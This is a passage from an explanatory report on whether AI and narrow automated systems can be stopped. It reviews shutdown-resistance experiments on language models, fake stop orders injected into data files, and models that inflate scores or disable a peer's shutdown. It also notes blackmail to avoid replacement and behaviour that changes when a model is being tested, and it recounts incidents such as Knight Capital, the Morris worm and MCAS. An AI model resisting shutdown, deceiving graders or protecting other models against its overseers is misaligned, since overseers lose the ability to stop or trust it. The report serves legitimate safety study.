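Qwen3-235B-Thinking came very close to the maximum safety score of 42, but Çağatan and Zhao found from its reasoning that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. It did not resist interruption because it did not understand that the tile could interrupt it. It walked straight onto the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

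The low scores are not evidence of resistance either. A model that pressed the button and then took the shortest route to the goal would have scored 38, whereas one that wandered for all 50 steps would have scored −50. GPT-4.1-mini must therefore have failed to find the goal in most of its runs. On this test, the safety score mainly measures whether a model can reach the goal. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models with reinforcement learning in four of the other gridworlds but not this one, so their study does not show whether rewards would teach a language model to press the button.

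Gallego's models started with more information. His prompts explained the grid's layout and how moves worked, but not what was dangerous, and the models had to plan all their moves in advance. Without any warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the 12-step route through the button, whether or not the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Claude could plan this route from a description, whereas A2C had needed extensive training to find it. However, the gridworlds have been public since 2017, so they may have been in Claude's training data.

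Gallego then added a warning each time the model stepped on the button, without saying what was wrong. Between rounds of three runs, the model reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. Claude soon switched to the eight-step route and still avoided the button when half the harmless steps also set off warnings. Gemini 3 Flash often failed to reach the goal with or without warnings, so its results are harder to interpret.

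In the rule it wrote for itself, Claude called the button's cell "a dangerous hazard" and the interruption tile safe. The rule produces the right behaviour in this grid, but it does not mention off switches or human control, so there is little reason to expect it to help with a different switch. Gallego also tried an office version of the task, in which an agent releasing software could either submit to a review that might halt the release or bypass the review. Both models set off five warnings in five runs for bypassing the review when their instructions were fixed, and none when they received feedback from the warnings.

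### A button within reach

The gridworld agents could disable their off switch because the researchers had put a button in the grid that did so. Without the button, the A2C agent's best option would be to take the direct route, for an average score of −29, since it would lose 100 points by staying away from the corridor. Training would still give it an incentive to avoid interruption, but it would have no way to do so. It could only move in four directions, so it could not copy itself, mislead anyone or look for another switch.

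Removing the button would also work much better than making it harder to reach. The agent earns more than −29 from the detour as long as it takes fewer than 79 steps, so an engineer would need a far bigger grid to discourage the agent by moving the button further away.

The experiments also leave out any opposition to the agent. Pressing the button always disables the off switch, and nobody notices, repairs the switch or cuts the power. The results are therefore evidence about whether an agent will try to avoid being stopped, but not about whether it could succeed against people who respond. They also provide no evidence about harm, because the workers the off switch is supposed to protect exist only in the description of the grid.

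The A2C agent also had a lot of practice. Its million steps, at most 100 per run, gave it at least 10,000 runs in which to stumble on the button and find out what happened without it. Few operators would stop a single machine thousands of times and let it learn from every stop, but a fleet could gather the same experience much faster. If staff halted each of 1,000 delivery robots ten times a day, and the robots shared what they learned, the fleet would have 10,000 interruptions a day to learn from.

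## Experiments with language models told to stop

The A2C agent had to learn through practice that a button disabled its off switch, but a language model agent can work this out from a few lines of text. None of the language models that researchers have told to stop is narrow, but the results still matter for narrow systems because they suggest why a system resists. A narrow system might well lack a drive to survive, but if language models resist just because a task is unfinished, a narrow system could resist for the same reason.

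### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, published in January 2026, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 language models. They gave each model maths problems, which it fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model received a notice that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

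OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Thorstad does not find this surprising, since the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and had given them no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt the work.

The results are harder to dismiss when the models were explicitly told to allow the shutdown. With that instruction in the user's message, GPT-5 never resisted, o3 resisted 2% of the time, and Grok 4 resisted 72% of the time. When the instruction added that Grok 4 should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Stricter wording reduced resistance in most models but did not always end it.

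Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the user's message. The highest rate of interference they found in any model explicitly told not to interfere was 97%. That figure presumably comes from tests using the system prompt, since Grok 4's rate was 72% with the instruction in the user's message. This is awkward for operators because standing rules usually go in the system prompt, so most operators would naturally put a rule about stopping there.

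Thorstad argues against generalising from the study because it used only one task, the models did no significant harm, and most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from Grok 4. These are good reasons to doubt that language models in general resist being stopped, but an atypical model can still cause trouble if many people use it.

### What clearer instructions change

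A team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each set of instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives these results:

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| To finish the problems, with no mention of shutdown beforehand | 7% |
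| To allow a shutdown if a notice came | 84% |
| That shutdown came before everything else, and how to let it happen | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

DeepMind counted anything other than immediately running the command as a failure, so a model that first saved its work or submitted its answers early also failed. The 93% failure rate in the first row is therefore not the rate at which Gemini sabotaged the shutdown. Palisade counted a failure only when a model got past the shutdown.

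In some runs, Gemini failed because it stopped using its tools altogether, apparently in an attempt to comply with the shutdown, when it was supposed to run the command once more. The improved instructions therefore also explained how to stop. They removed the behaviour in o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 runs.

Palisade's clearest wording worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's own test. The DeepMind team concluded that models may be too sensitive to how people phrase instructions. Two teams of specialists tried to write an unambiguous order and got different results, so an ordinary operator could hardly be sure of getting it right the first time.

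A model with a perfect score in 1,000 runs may also still fail on rare occasions. A model that fails an average of once in every 400 runs would complete 1,000 runs without a failure about 8% of the time. The DeepMind team expects that resistance could return in a modified test.

### Survival, confusion or the habit of finishing

A model with a drive to survive should avoid shutdown whatever its task, especially when shutdown means deletion. Gemini complied every time when it expected to be deleted, which is evidence against a strong drive of this kind. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) found something similar in a wider set of tasks. It gave ten models ordinary office and computing jobs, such as keeping a training run going when a cost limit was about to end it, or finishing an analysis before the computer went out of service. Each job had an official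 procedure and a forbidden shortcut, which in some cases meant tampering with a shutdown.

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Emphasising that the agent's existence was at stake lowered the rate by 0.5 percentage points, and calling the task critical did not change it. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. When the shortcut was allowed, models took it less often if it was useless for the task. In 74 of the 83 cases that a closer review confirmed, the model had tried the official procedure first. This behaviour looks much more like an attempt to finish the task than an attempt to stay alive.

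Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *SurvAIval*, which put 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown, give up access to a system or pass its work to a replacement. The models acted to preserve themselves in 26.4% of runs. The share of runs in which the agent blocked the outcome the person needed fell from 24% to 12% when the scenario threatened the agent with restrictions instead of deletion. Of the eight pressures the researchers tested, the severity of the threat was also the only one whose reduction made agents less likely to act while citing their own fate.

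That is the best evidence here for something like a survival drive, but it has other possible explanations. Deletion is permanent, so a cautious assistant might hesitate over it for the same reason it would hesitate to delete a customer's files. A model might also be playing the part of a threatened AI, since its training data contains many examples of that role. The definition is also broad, including pleading, delaying and handing the decision back to the person. Because the person has left the decision to the agent, an agent that stays on is not necessarily disobeying an order.

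Ambiguous instructions explain much of what happened in the maths test. If a model is told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, it is unclear which order matters more. In the runs where Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning included the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle 33% of the time without an advance warning and 89% of the time with one. But ambiguity does not easily explain Grok 4's 67%, because an order to allow shutdown even if it interferes with the task is clear enough to most people.

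Training could explain why a model puts the task first in such conflicts. Developers train many recent models by reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems, using a program to check the final answer. A model that stops halfway gets no reward, so training may strengthen a habit of getting past obstacles to an answer. The A2C agent learned to press its button in a similar way. This explanation fits the finding that models readily shut down once they had submitted their answers, and it does not require them to care about their own existence. But models given ambiguous instructions would also shut down at that point, because a finished task no longer conflicts with a shutdown.

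A direct test would have to vary the training and keep the instructions the same. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites older evidence of this kind from Ethan Perez and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. But they used questionnaires, and a model's answers don't establish what it would do with a command line, or why.

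Training can also accidentally make a model resist shutdown. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small sets of ordinary-looking training examples that cause unexpected behaviour. The search found 6,575 such sets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Most sets had about 150 examples, and the search used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of sets covering the various behaviours picked the right side effect 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The tests covered what models wrote, not what they did with tools, but they suggest that even a model with very little ability can acquire a tendency to argue against being shut down.

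These explanations overlap, and a dispute about them in the comments on the DeepMind article depended largely on what people meant by self-preservation. One reader argued that the models had recognised an instrumental incentive to stay on and reasoned from it. On this view, a clear order to allow shutdown hides the problem, because it outweighs that reasoning only in that case. A member of the DeepMind team distinguished the narrow reasoning that shutdown would prevent the task at hand from a general tendency to stay on, which training might produce. He thought the narrow reasoning and ordinary instruction-following were enough to explain the results.

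On the present evidence, most of the resistance in these tests comes from a tendency to finish the task, made worse by unclear orders. A weak drive to survive remains possible, particularly in the Gemini models, which had some of the highest rates in both *Instrumental Choices* and *SurvAIval*. For narrow systems, the tendency to finish the task is what matters. It could lead the factory scheduling program, for example, to keep postponing its weekly halt without any drive to survive.

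### Stop orders during recorded work

Solving maths problems with a shutdown script is an odd situation, which a model may well recognise as a test. In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Elliott Thornley, published *ShutdownMod*, which tests models in the middle of more ordinary work. They take a recording of an AI agent at work, cut it off at some point, insert an order to stop and see how a model responds. They present the earlier work to the model as its own history, even if another model did it.

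The experiment tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified contains real software bugs to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks for an agent, and SWE-chat contains conversations between developers and AI coding assistants. Each recording had ten cut-off points and six versions of the order to stop, for a total of 63,000 tests (7 × 150 × 10 × 6). The versions included a plain "Stop now, please", a production emergency, a cancelled task and a warning that the budget was nearly spent.

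A model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or ask for a check of the order's digital signature to confirm that the real operator had sent it. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or tried to continue working. The non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, had the highest rate of any model on a single source, at 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

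These figures leave out runs in which the model neither stopped nor clearly continued, such as those with empty or badly formatted replies. Counting these runs as non-compliance raises the rates to 3.2%, 9.7% and 3.3%. A garbled reply is also a failure for an operator who wants an agent to stop, although a much less worrying one than a refusal.

Some of the counted failures were not really resistance either. On SWE-chat, Qwen did not comply with the plain order to stop in 18.2% of tests. But in 46% of all non-compliant responses to that order, the model accepted the order in words and then used the command for postponing. Other cases were more deliberate. In one, the Chinese model Kimi K3 confirmed that the order was genuine but postponed the stop anyway, because it had finished a fix and not yet submitted it.

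Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the stated reasons. The main ones, as percentages of the non-compliant responses, were:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order looks suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| The model accepts the order but postpones it | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
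| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

The reason a model states may not be the real cause, and most responses on SWE-bench gave no reason. Still, the table is consistent with the idea that models keep going because their work is unfinished. The effect of timing on SWE-bench also fits this idea. Non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end, and more of the later responses mentioned that the work was almost done. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because it treated the order as suspicious less often.

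The budget warning told models to stop at once because they had used 95% of their allowance, but some took it as a reason to hurry. Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". An operator can avoid this by leaving out the reason, or perhaps by giving a better one. Orders saying that someone had cancelled the task produced the least non-compliance on all three sources.

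The SWE-chat tests are probably the most realistic. Two other AI models judged how likely each transcript was to come from a test. They gave SWE-chat an average of 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts of real use, while SWE-bench scored 0.95 and Terminal-Bench 0.98. Realism matters because a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, described by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to try to prevent its replacement in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test.

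ShutdownMod measures only how a model responds to a single order to stop. The surrounding system blocked every attempt the model made to continue, so the tests did not show whether it could have kept running. The model also had no way to prevent the order from being sent. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a model that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score.

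### Real orders and fake ones

An agent that obeys every stop order it reads is easy to sabotage, because anyone who can put text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page or a data file, can halt it. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and developers try to make models ignore instructions that arrive this way. A model that doubts an unsigned stop order is therefore partly doing what its developers want.

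Biyani and colleagues also ran the tests without the signature check and then hid fake orders in files and database results that the models had to read. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench. Its second column counts only responses that postponed, refused or tried to continue, and the next two count every response that did not stop.

| Model | Non-compliant, with signature check | Did not stop, with check | Did not stop, without check | Stopped for a fake order |
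|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Six of the seven models stopped less reliably without the check. Fable 5's failure rate, for example, rose from 6.1% to 23.0%, and it failed to stop in 70% of runs with the budget warning alone. Biyani and colleagues compare the second column with the fourth, which makes the check look even more useful, but those columns count different things. The fairer comparison reverses the result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which failed to stop four times as often with the check, mainly because a fifth of its replies registered neither a stop nor a clear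 attempt to continue.

Models don't always use a check that is available to them. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen confirmed the signature in 63% of its runs. It did not comply in 1.8% of those runs and in 28.7% of the rest. Confirming the signature may have made Qwen more likely to stop, or Qwen may have checked more often in runs where it was already likely to stop.

Biyani and colleagues conclude that, without a way to check whether a stop order is real, agents that ignore fewer real orders fall for more fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly every real order and for most of the fakes, while Qwen ignored every fake and almost half of the real orders. But the trade-off is probably less severe than these figures suggest. All the fakes used the same wording, an emergency halt from a human overseer, and models obeyed real orders with that wording much more often than real orders with other wording.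 Kimi and DeepSeek obeyed every real order with that wording and fell for only five of the 32 fakes each. Fable 5 failed to stop for 4% of the real ones and fell for one fake. These models could apparently tell a message addressed to them from a line in a data file, at least when the message was clear. The estimates are rough because each model was tested on only 32 fakes.

Narrow systems need not have this problem. A warehouse robot's emergency stop works without interpreting language, so the robot can't misread it as a trick. An operator can also end the program that runs a language model without instructing the model to stop. The model's compliance matters most when the operator relies on it, for example because an abrupt halt would leave work in a dangerous state.

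### Models that protect other models

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune article, reports on a study by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. Companies increasingly use one AI agent to supervise another, so the researchers tested whether a model would let another model be shut down. Seven models worked for a fictional AI company, where they graded another model or managed the files that contained it. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody had told the models to prevent this, but all seven sometimes did, for example by inflating the other model's scores.

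Rates varied greatly. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical, while the other models tended to act in secret. Protection was weaker but did not disappear when the two models had a history of conflict. A second group, from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, found that agents tried to prevent a partner's shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to the Russian news site AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026).

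A drive to survive does not easily explain these results, since the protecting model was not the one facing shutdown. An urge to finish the task does not explain them well either, because protecting the other model meant doing the task badly. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley study, says her team does not know the cause. Its list of possible causes includes role-playing, patterns in the training data and safety training that has taught models to avoid harm too broadly. The fictional company makes role-playing plausible, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also often protected other models when the researchers used the same agent software as businesses.

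The presence of another model also affected self-preservation. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it had information about another model and in 1% when it did not. The risk for operators is that a supervising model might not pass on a stop order, or might hide evidence that one was needed. A simple program that cuts the power when a reading goes too high does not pose this risk.

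### Whether more capable models resist more

Palisade's results suggest that resistance rises with capability, since the three models that resisted most were also the most capable. ShutdownMod suggests the opposite. Qwen 3.8 27B, by far the smallest model tested, was the least compliant overall, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 were among the most compliant.

Part of the difference comes from what the two studies measured. Palisade counted a model as resisting only if it got past the shutdown, so a weak model that tried and failed counted as not resisting. More capable models would therefore score higher on Palisade's measure even if all models tried equally often. In ShutdownMod, a model could fail just by continuing with its work, which takes no special skill.

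Biyani and colleagues also gave 19 models the plain order to stop on SWE-bench, without a signature check. In several families, the larger or newer model did better:

- **Qwen:** 78% non-compliance for a 9-billion-parameter model and 6% for the newer 27-billion-parameter one.
- **DeepSeek V4:** 20% for Flash and 8% for Pro.
- **Kimi:** 16% for K2.6 and 4% for K3.
- **Claude Opus:** 8% for version 4.5 and 0% for versions 4.8 and 5.

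Claude Sonnet 5's rate of 44% does not fit the pattern. The figures are imprecise because each comes from only 50 responses. In another set of 50 with the same order, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 18% instead of 8%.

The main ShutdownMod tests cannot settle how capability affects compliance. They covered only seven models, so a correlation between the two would have to be stronger than about 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, since the models came from seven developers and differed in size, age, training data and safety training. A company with the money to train a very capable model can also spend more on teaching it to stop. If that extra training is why its model complies, a rival could train an equally capable model that doesn't comply.

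The choice of test matters at least as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro was non-compliant in at most 1.1% of ShutdownMod's tests with a signature check, took forbidden shortcuts in 16.7% of its runs in *Instrumental Choices*, and acted to preserve itself in 64% of its runs in *SurvAIval*. Its capability was the same in all three. The newer Gemini 4 Argon, also a Google model, had the lowest rate in *SurvAIval*, at 4%.

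Greater capability could also reduce accidental non-compliance while making deliberate non-compliance more likely. A better model is less likely to misread an order or use the wrong command, but it is also better at detecting that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, and at recognising a test. Total non-compliance might therefore fall as models improve, while the deliberate share of it grows. To separate these effects, a developer could train models of several sizes with the same data and methods, give them the same stop orders, and record which of the models that carried on had first understood the order.

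## Simple automation that people could not stop in time

Trading software, computer worms and a flight-control program have all kept running while people tried to stop them. They had no general ability, and few learned from experience. They also had no drive to survive or finish a task, so the outcome in each case depended on Wiener's condition, which is whether people can notice a problem, decide what to do and act before the harm is irreversible.

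### Trading faster than people can react

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

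The software split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders. The old code counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left the old code unable to stop when an order was filled, and did not retest it. In 2012 Knight installed new code and reused the setting that had once switched on the old code, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Seven servers handled the day's orders correctly, but the eighth ran the old code and kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled.

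Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts as soon as the market opened, but that account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, Knight's systems had already sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the old code, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them. The router stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the fault. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old code on those servers as well.

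The speed of Knight's trading explains why the loss was so large better than it explains why no one stopped it sooner. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could block orders. The firm built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, or roughly $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes, so an automatic stop at the limit would probably have halted the orders almost at once. A person could not have reacted that fast, but could have disconnected the router well before the 45 minutes were up. The SEC found that Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to do so.

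Knight never recovered the loss and merged with another firm within a year. The effect on the market was smaller, although 37 stocks moved by more than 10%, which gave some investors worse prices.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 involved much larger sums, but the program that set it off followed its user's instructions. A mutual fund company was using it to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program aimed to sell the equivalent of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If panic doubled the volume, it would try to sell 18,000, even if few people wanted to buy.

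The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the selling at first. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders and the market's other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts. By 2:45:28 p.m., waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

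At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through until the market reopened with an auction. Prices then stabilised. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's operator, said the contract rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes. The timing suggests the pause helped, though buyers might have come back without it.

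The pause held back every program in that market at once, so nobody had to find the sell program or switch it off. But it applied only to that market. *Designing a Socio-Technical Business Process for Analyzing Information Quality Requirements* (2020) notes that the New York Stock Exchange did not pause trading when the Chicago exchange did. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices.

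The main US share indexes fell by more than 6% and rebounded within about 36 minutes, according to *Investigation of Flash Crash via Topological Data Analysis* (2020). Exchanges also cancelled some trades, WatersTechnology's *CME, Nextam* reported at the time. The harm was therefore very large for a few minutes but mostly reversible.

### Worms that outlasted attempts to remove them

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet, which connected about 60,000 computers at the time. GAO (1989), a report by the US Congress's investigative office, says that the first sites noticed the worm at 9 p.m. and that it had infected thousands of computers by early the next morning. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the network estimated that it infected 1,000 to 3,000 computers in total. Press accounts gave a figure of 6,000, which assumed that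 every site was as badly affected as MIT, where about 10% of machines had the worm.

Switching off an infected computer stopped the copy running on it, but other copies could infect the computer again. Morris had programmed the worm to check whether each computer already had a copy and, if so, normally to leave it alone. He worried that defenders would make their computers falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he underestimated how often the worm would make this check. An infected computer that was checked 70 times would get about ten extra copies, and many machines slowed down or crashed.

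Morris deliberately made his worm hard to remove, though the worm itself had no goal of surviving. When he saw how fast it was spreading, he and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the message arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. Many sites disconnected to protect themselves, but GAO notes that this also made it harder to share fixes.

University experts had removed the worm from most sites within two days. The Harvard researcher estimated the total cost at between $100,000 and $10 million, mainly in lost computer and staff time. The worm did no lasting damage, but this was partly luck, since experts told GAO that a slightly different program could have erased files or secretly altered them for weeks.

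Conficker was much harder to remove. The worm began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had released a patch that would have blocked it. Each day, infected computers used a formula to generate a new list of 250 web addresses, which they contacted for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of these addresses to control the computers, so defenders had to block all of them.

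An informal group of companies and researchers managed to block the internet addresses through which the Conficker worm's author could send it instructions. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, the defenders had less than three weeks to arrange cooperation with more than 100 countries. Despite a few errors, they largely succeeded in cutting the author off from the infected machines, but they did not manage to clean those machines, which they regarded as their biggest failure.

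Dark Reading's *Microsoft Conficker Worm Remains Ongoing Threat* (2012) puts the number of infected machines at about 6.5 million when the defenders neutralised the network and 1.7 million at the end of 2011. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million remained six years after the outbreak, based on records of the machines' attempts to get instructions. All these counts are rough. In October 2009, eWeek reported more than 7 million infected internet addresses but noted that nobody knew the number of machines, since one machine can use several addresses.

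Conficker was slow to remove partly because it disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus programs and blocked access to security websites. But the main problem was that the defenders had no right to clean the infected machines remotely, and the millions of people who owned them did not know about the infection or did nothing about it. Asghari and colleagues found that national centres set up to help people remove such infections had no visible effect on Conficker. They also suggest that some internet providers thought the neutralised worm was not dangerous enough to bother their customers about.

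Conficker's best-known use was to sell fake antivirus software, which nearly a million people bought for $50 to $100. The fraud was serious, but defenders had feared much worse because the network could have attacked critical parts of the internet. By 2015 nobody controlled the worm, since the attackers had long ago abandoned it, but it was still running on hundreds of thousands of computers.

### A flight-control program that pilots had to keep countering

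MCAS, a program on Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, was the most harmful of these systems and one of the simplest. When a sensor showed that the aircraft was pointing up too steeply, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The original version relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left the program out of the pilots' manual.

Pilots could counter MCAS with a switch on the control column. But if the sensor still showed too steep an angle five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 kept triggering MCAS. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

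The aircraft had two switches that could stop the automation from moving the stabiliser by cutting power to its motor. A different crew had used them on the same aircraft the previous evening, after the same fault, and had landed safely. The crew of Flight 610 did not use them. They had only minutes to work out which of several possible problems they were facing, with alarms sounding.

After the crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots about the switches. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The crew then had to move the stabiliser with a hand-operated wheel, which was too hard to turn because the aircraft was flying so fast. They apparently switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

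In the cockpit, the problem was mainly that Boeing had given the program too much authority. It could move the stabiliser so far that pilots could not hold the nose up by pulling on the control column. Regulators could have grounded the whole fleet at any time. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and airlines and passengers depended on it. Regulators grounded the fleet within days of the second crash, which ended the danger, but the two crashes had already killed 346 people.

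### Stops that came later

In each case, people added safeguards afterwards. After the Flash Crash, US stock exchanges introduced automatic five-minute pauses for any share whose price moves too fast. The filing *Modification of CME and CBOT Equity Index price limit methodology* (Elliott, 2012) set out changes to align the Chicago exchange's limits with the stock market's trading halts, addressing the lack of coordination in 2010. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes current safeguards, including a two-minute pause if some futures move more than 3.5% within an hour overnight. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, activates only once per event, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the control column.

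Requiring safeguards does not ensure that firms have adequate ones. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule that required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above set financial limits. The rule was in force when Knight's software failed, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it. They had checked that the existing controls worked but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

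Organisations also tend to fix only the last failure. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its systems traded on leftover test data. It changed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Similarly, the pauses in the share market did not cover US government bonds, whose prices rose and fell sharply in a "flash rally" in October 2014. On the LSE's business blog, Kirilenko and his co-authors cite the rally as a reason to design ways to stop crashes before they happen.

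### How far the analogy goes

These cases show that people can lose control of a narrow system, at least for a while, even when it does not resist them. They are weaker evidence that this could be catastrophic. Knight's loss was about a third of Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold for loss of control, and the highest estimate for the Morris worm was less than 1% of it. The 737 MAX disaster far exceeded the threshold, since the grounding alone cost Boeing many billions of dollars, but regulators could still stop the fleet. Conficker was extremely persistent but did limited damage, and the Flash Crash was severe but ended within the hour, so neither fits the Apollo scheme well.

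These are also among the best-known failures of their kind, so it is reassuring that even they had limits. Some limits came from the systems' narrowness, since Knight's router could only trade shares and the Morris worm could infect only two types of computer. Other limits came from what people had put the systems in charge of, which can change.

An engineer might object that these were ordinary engineering failures that had little to do with AI. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented Knight's loss, and a second sensor would probably have prevented both 737 MAX crashes. In most of the cases, people also could have stopped the system but did not know they needed to or did not act in time. On this view, the remedies are testing, backups and clear instructions, and talk of machines escaping human control only distracts from them.

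The objection is largely right about the remedies, but it does not refute the claim that narrow systems can get out of control. An engineering failure is a loss of control if people want to end its effects and cannot. The objection does show that these cases provide little evidence about systems that work against their operators. Knight's router did not react when technicians tried to stop it, and MCAS, which had no representation of the pilots, started again because of a timer and a sensor reading.

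Learning could change this. A trading program that learned by trial and error might earn less whenever its sales triggered a pause. It could then learn to push prices down by 3.4% an hour, just below the limit, without any concept of a safeguard, much as the A2C agent learned to press its button. Engineers' tests would also be less reliable, because the program could behave differently after a month of trading.

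An AI worm would differ from earlier worms mainly in being able to devise its own new tricks. Conficker adapted to its defenders only because a person kept rewriting it, and it stopped improving once the defenders blocked that person's instructions. The same defence would fail against a program that could devise its own. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, warns that an AI system that copied itself onto thousands of computers could become difficult or impossible to shut down, and says that this is already a serious problem with computer viruses. Conficker supports her point about the difficulty of removal.

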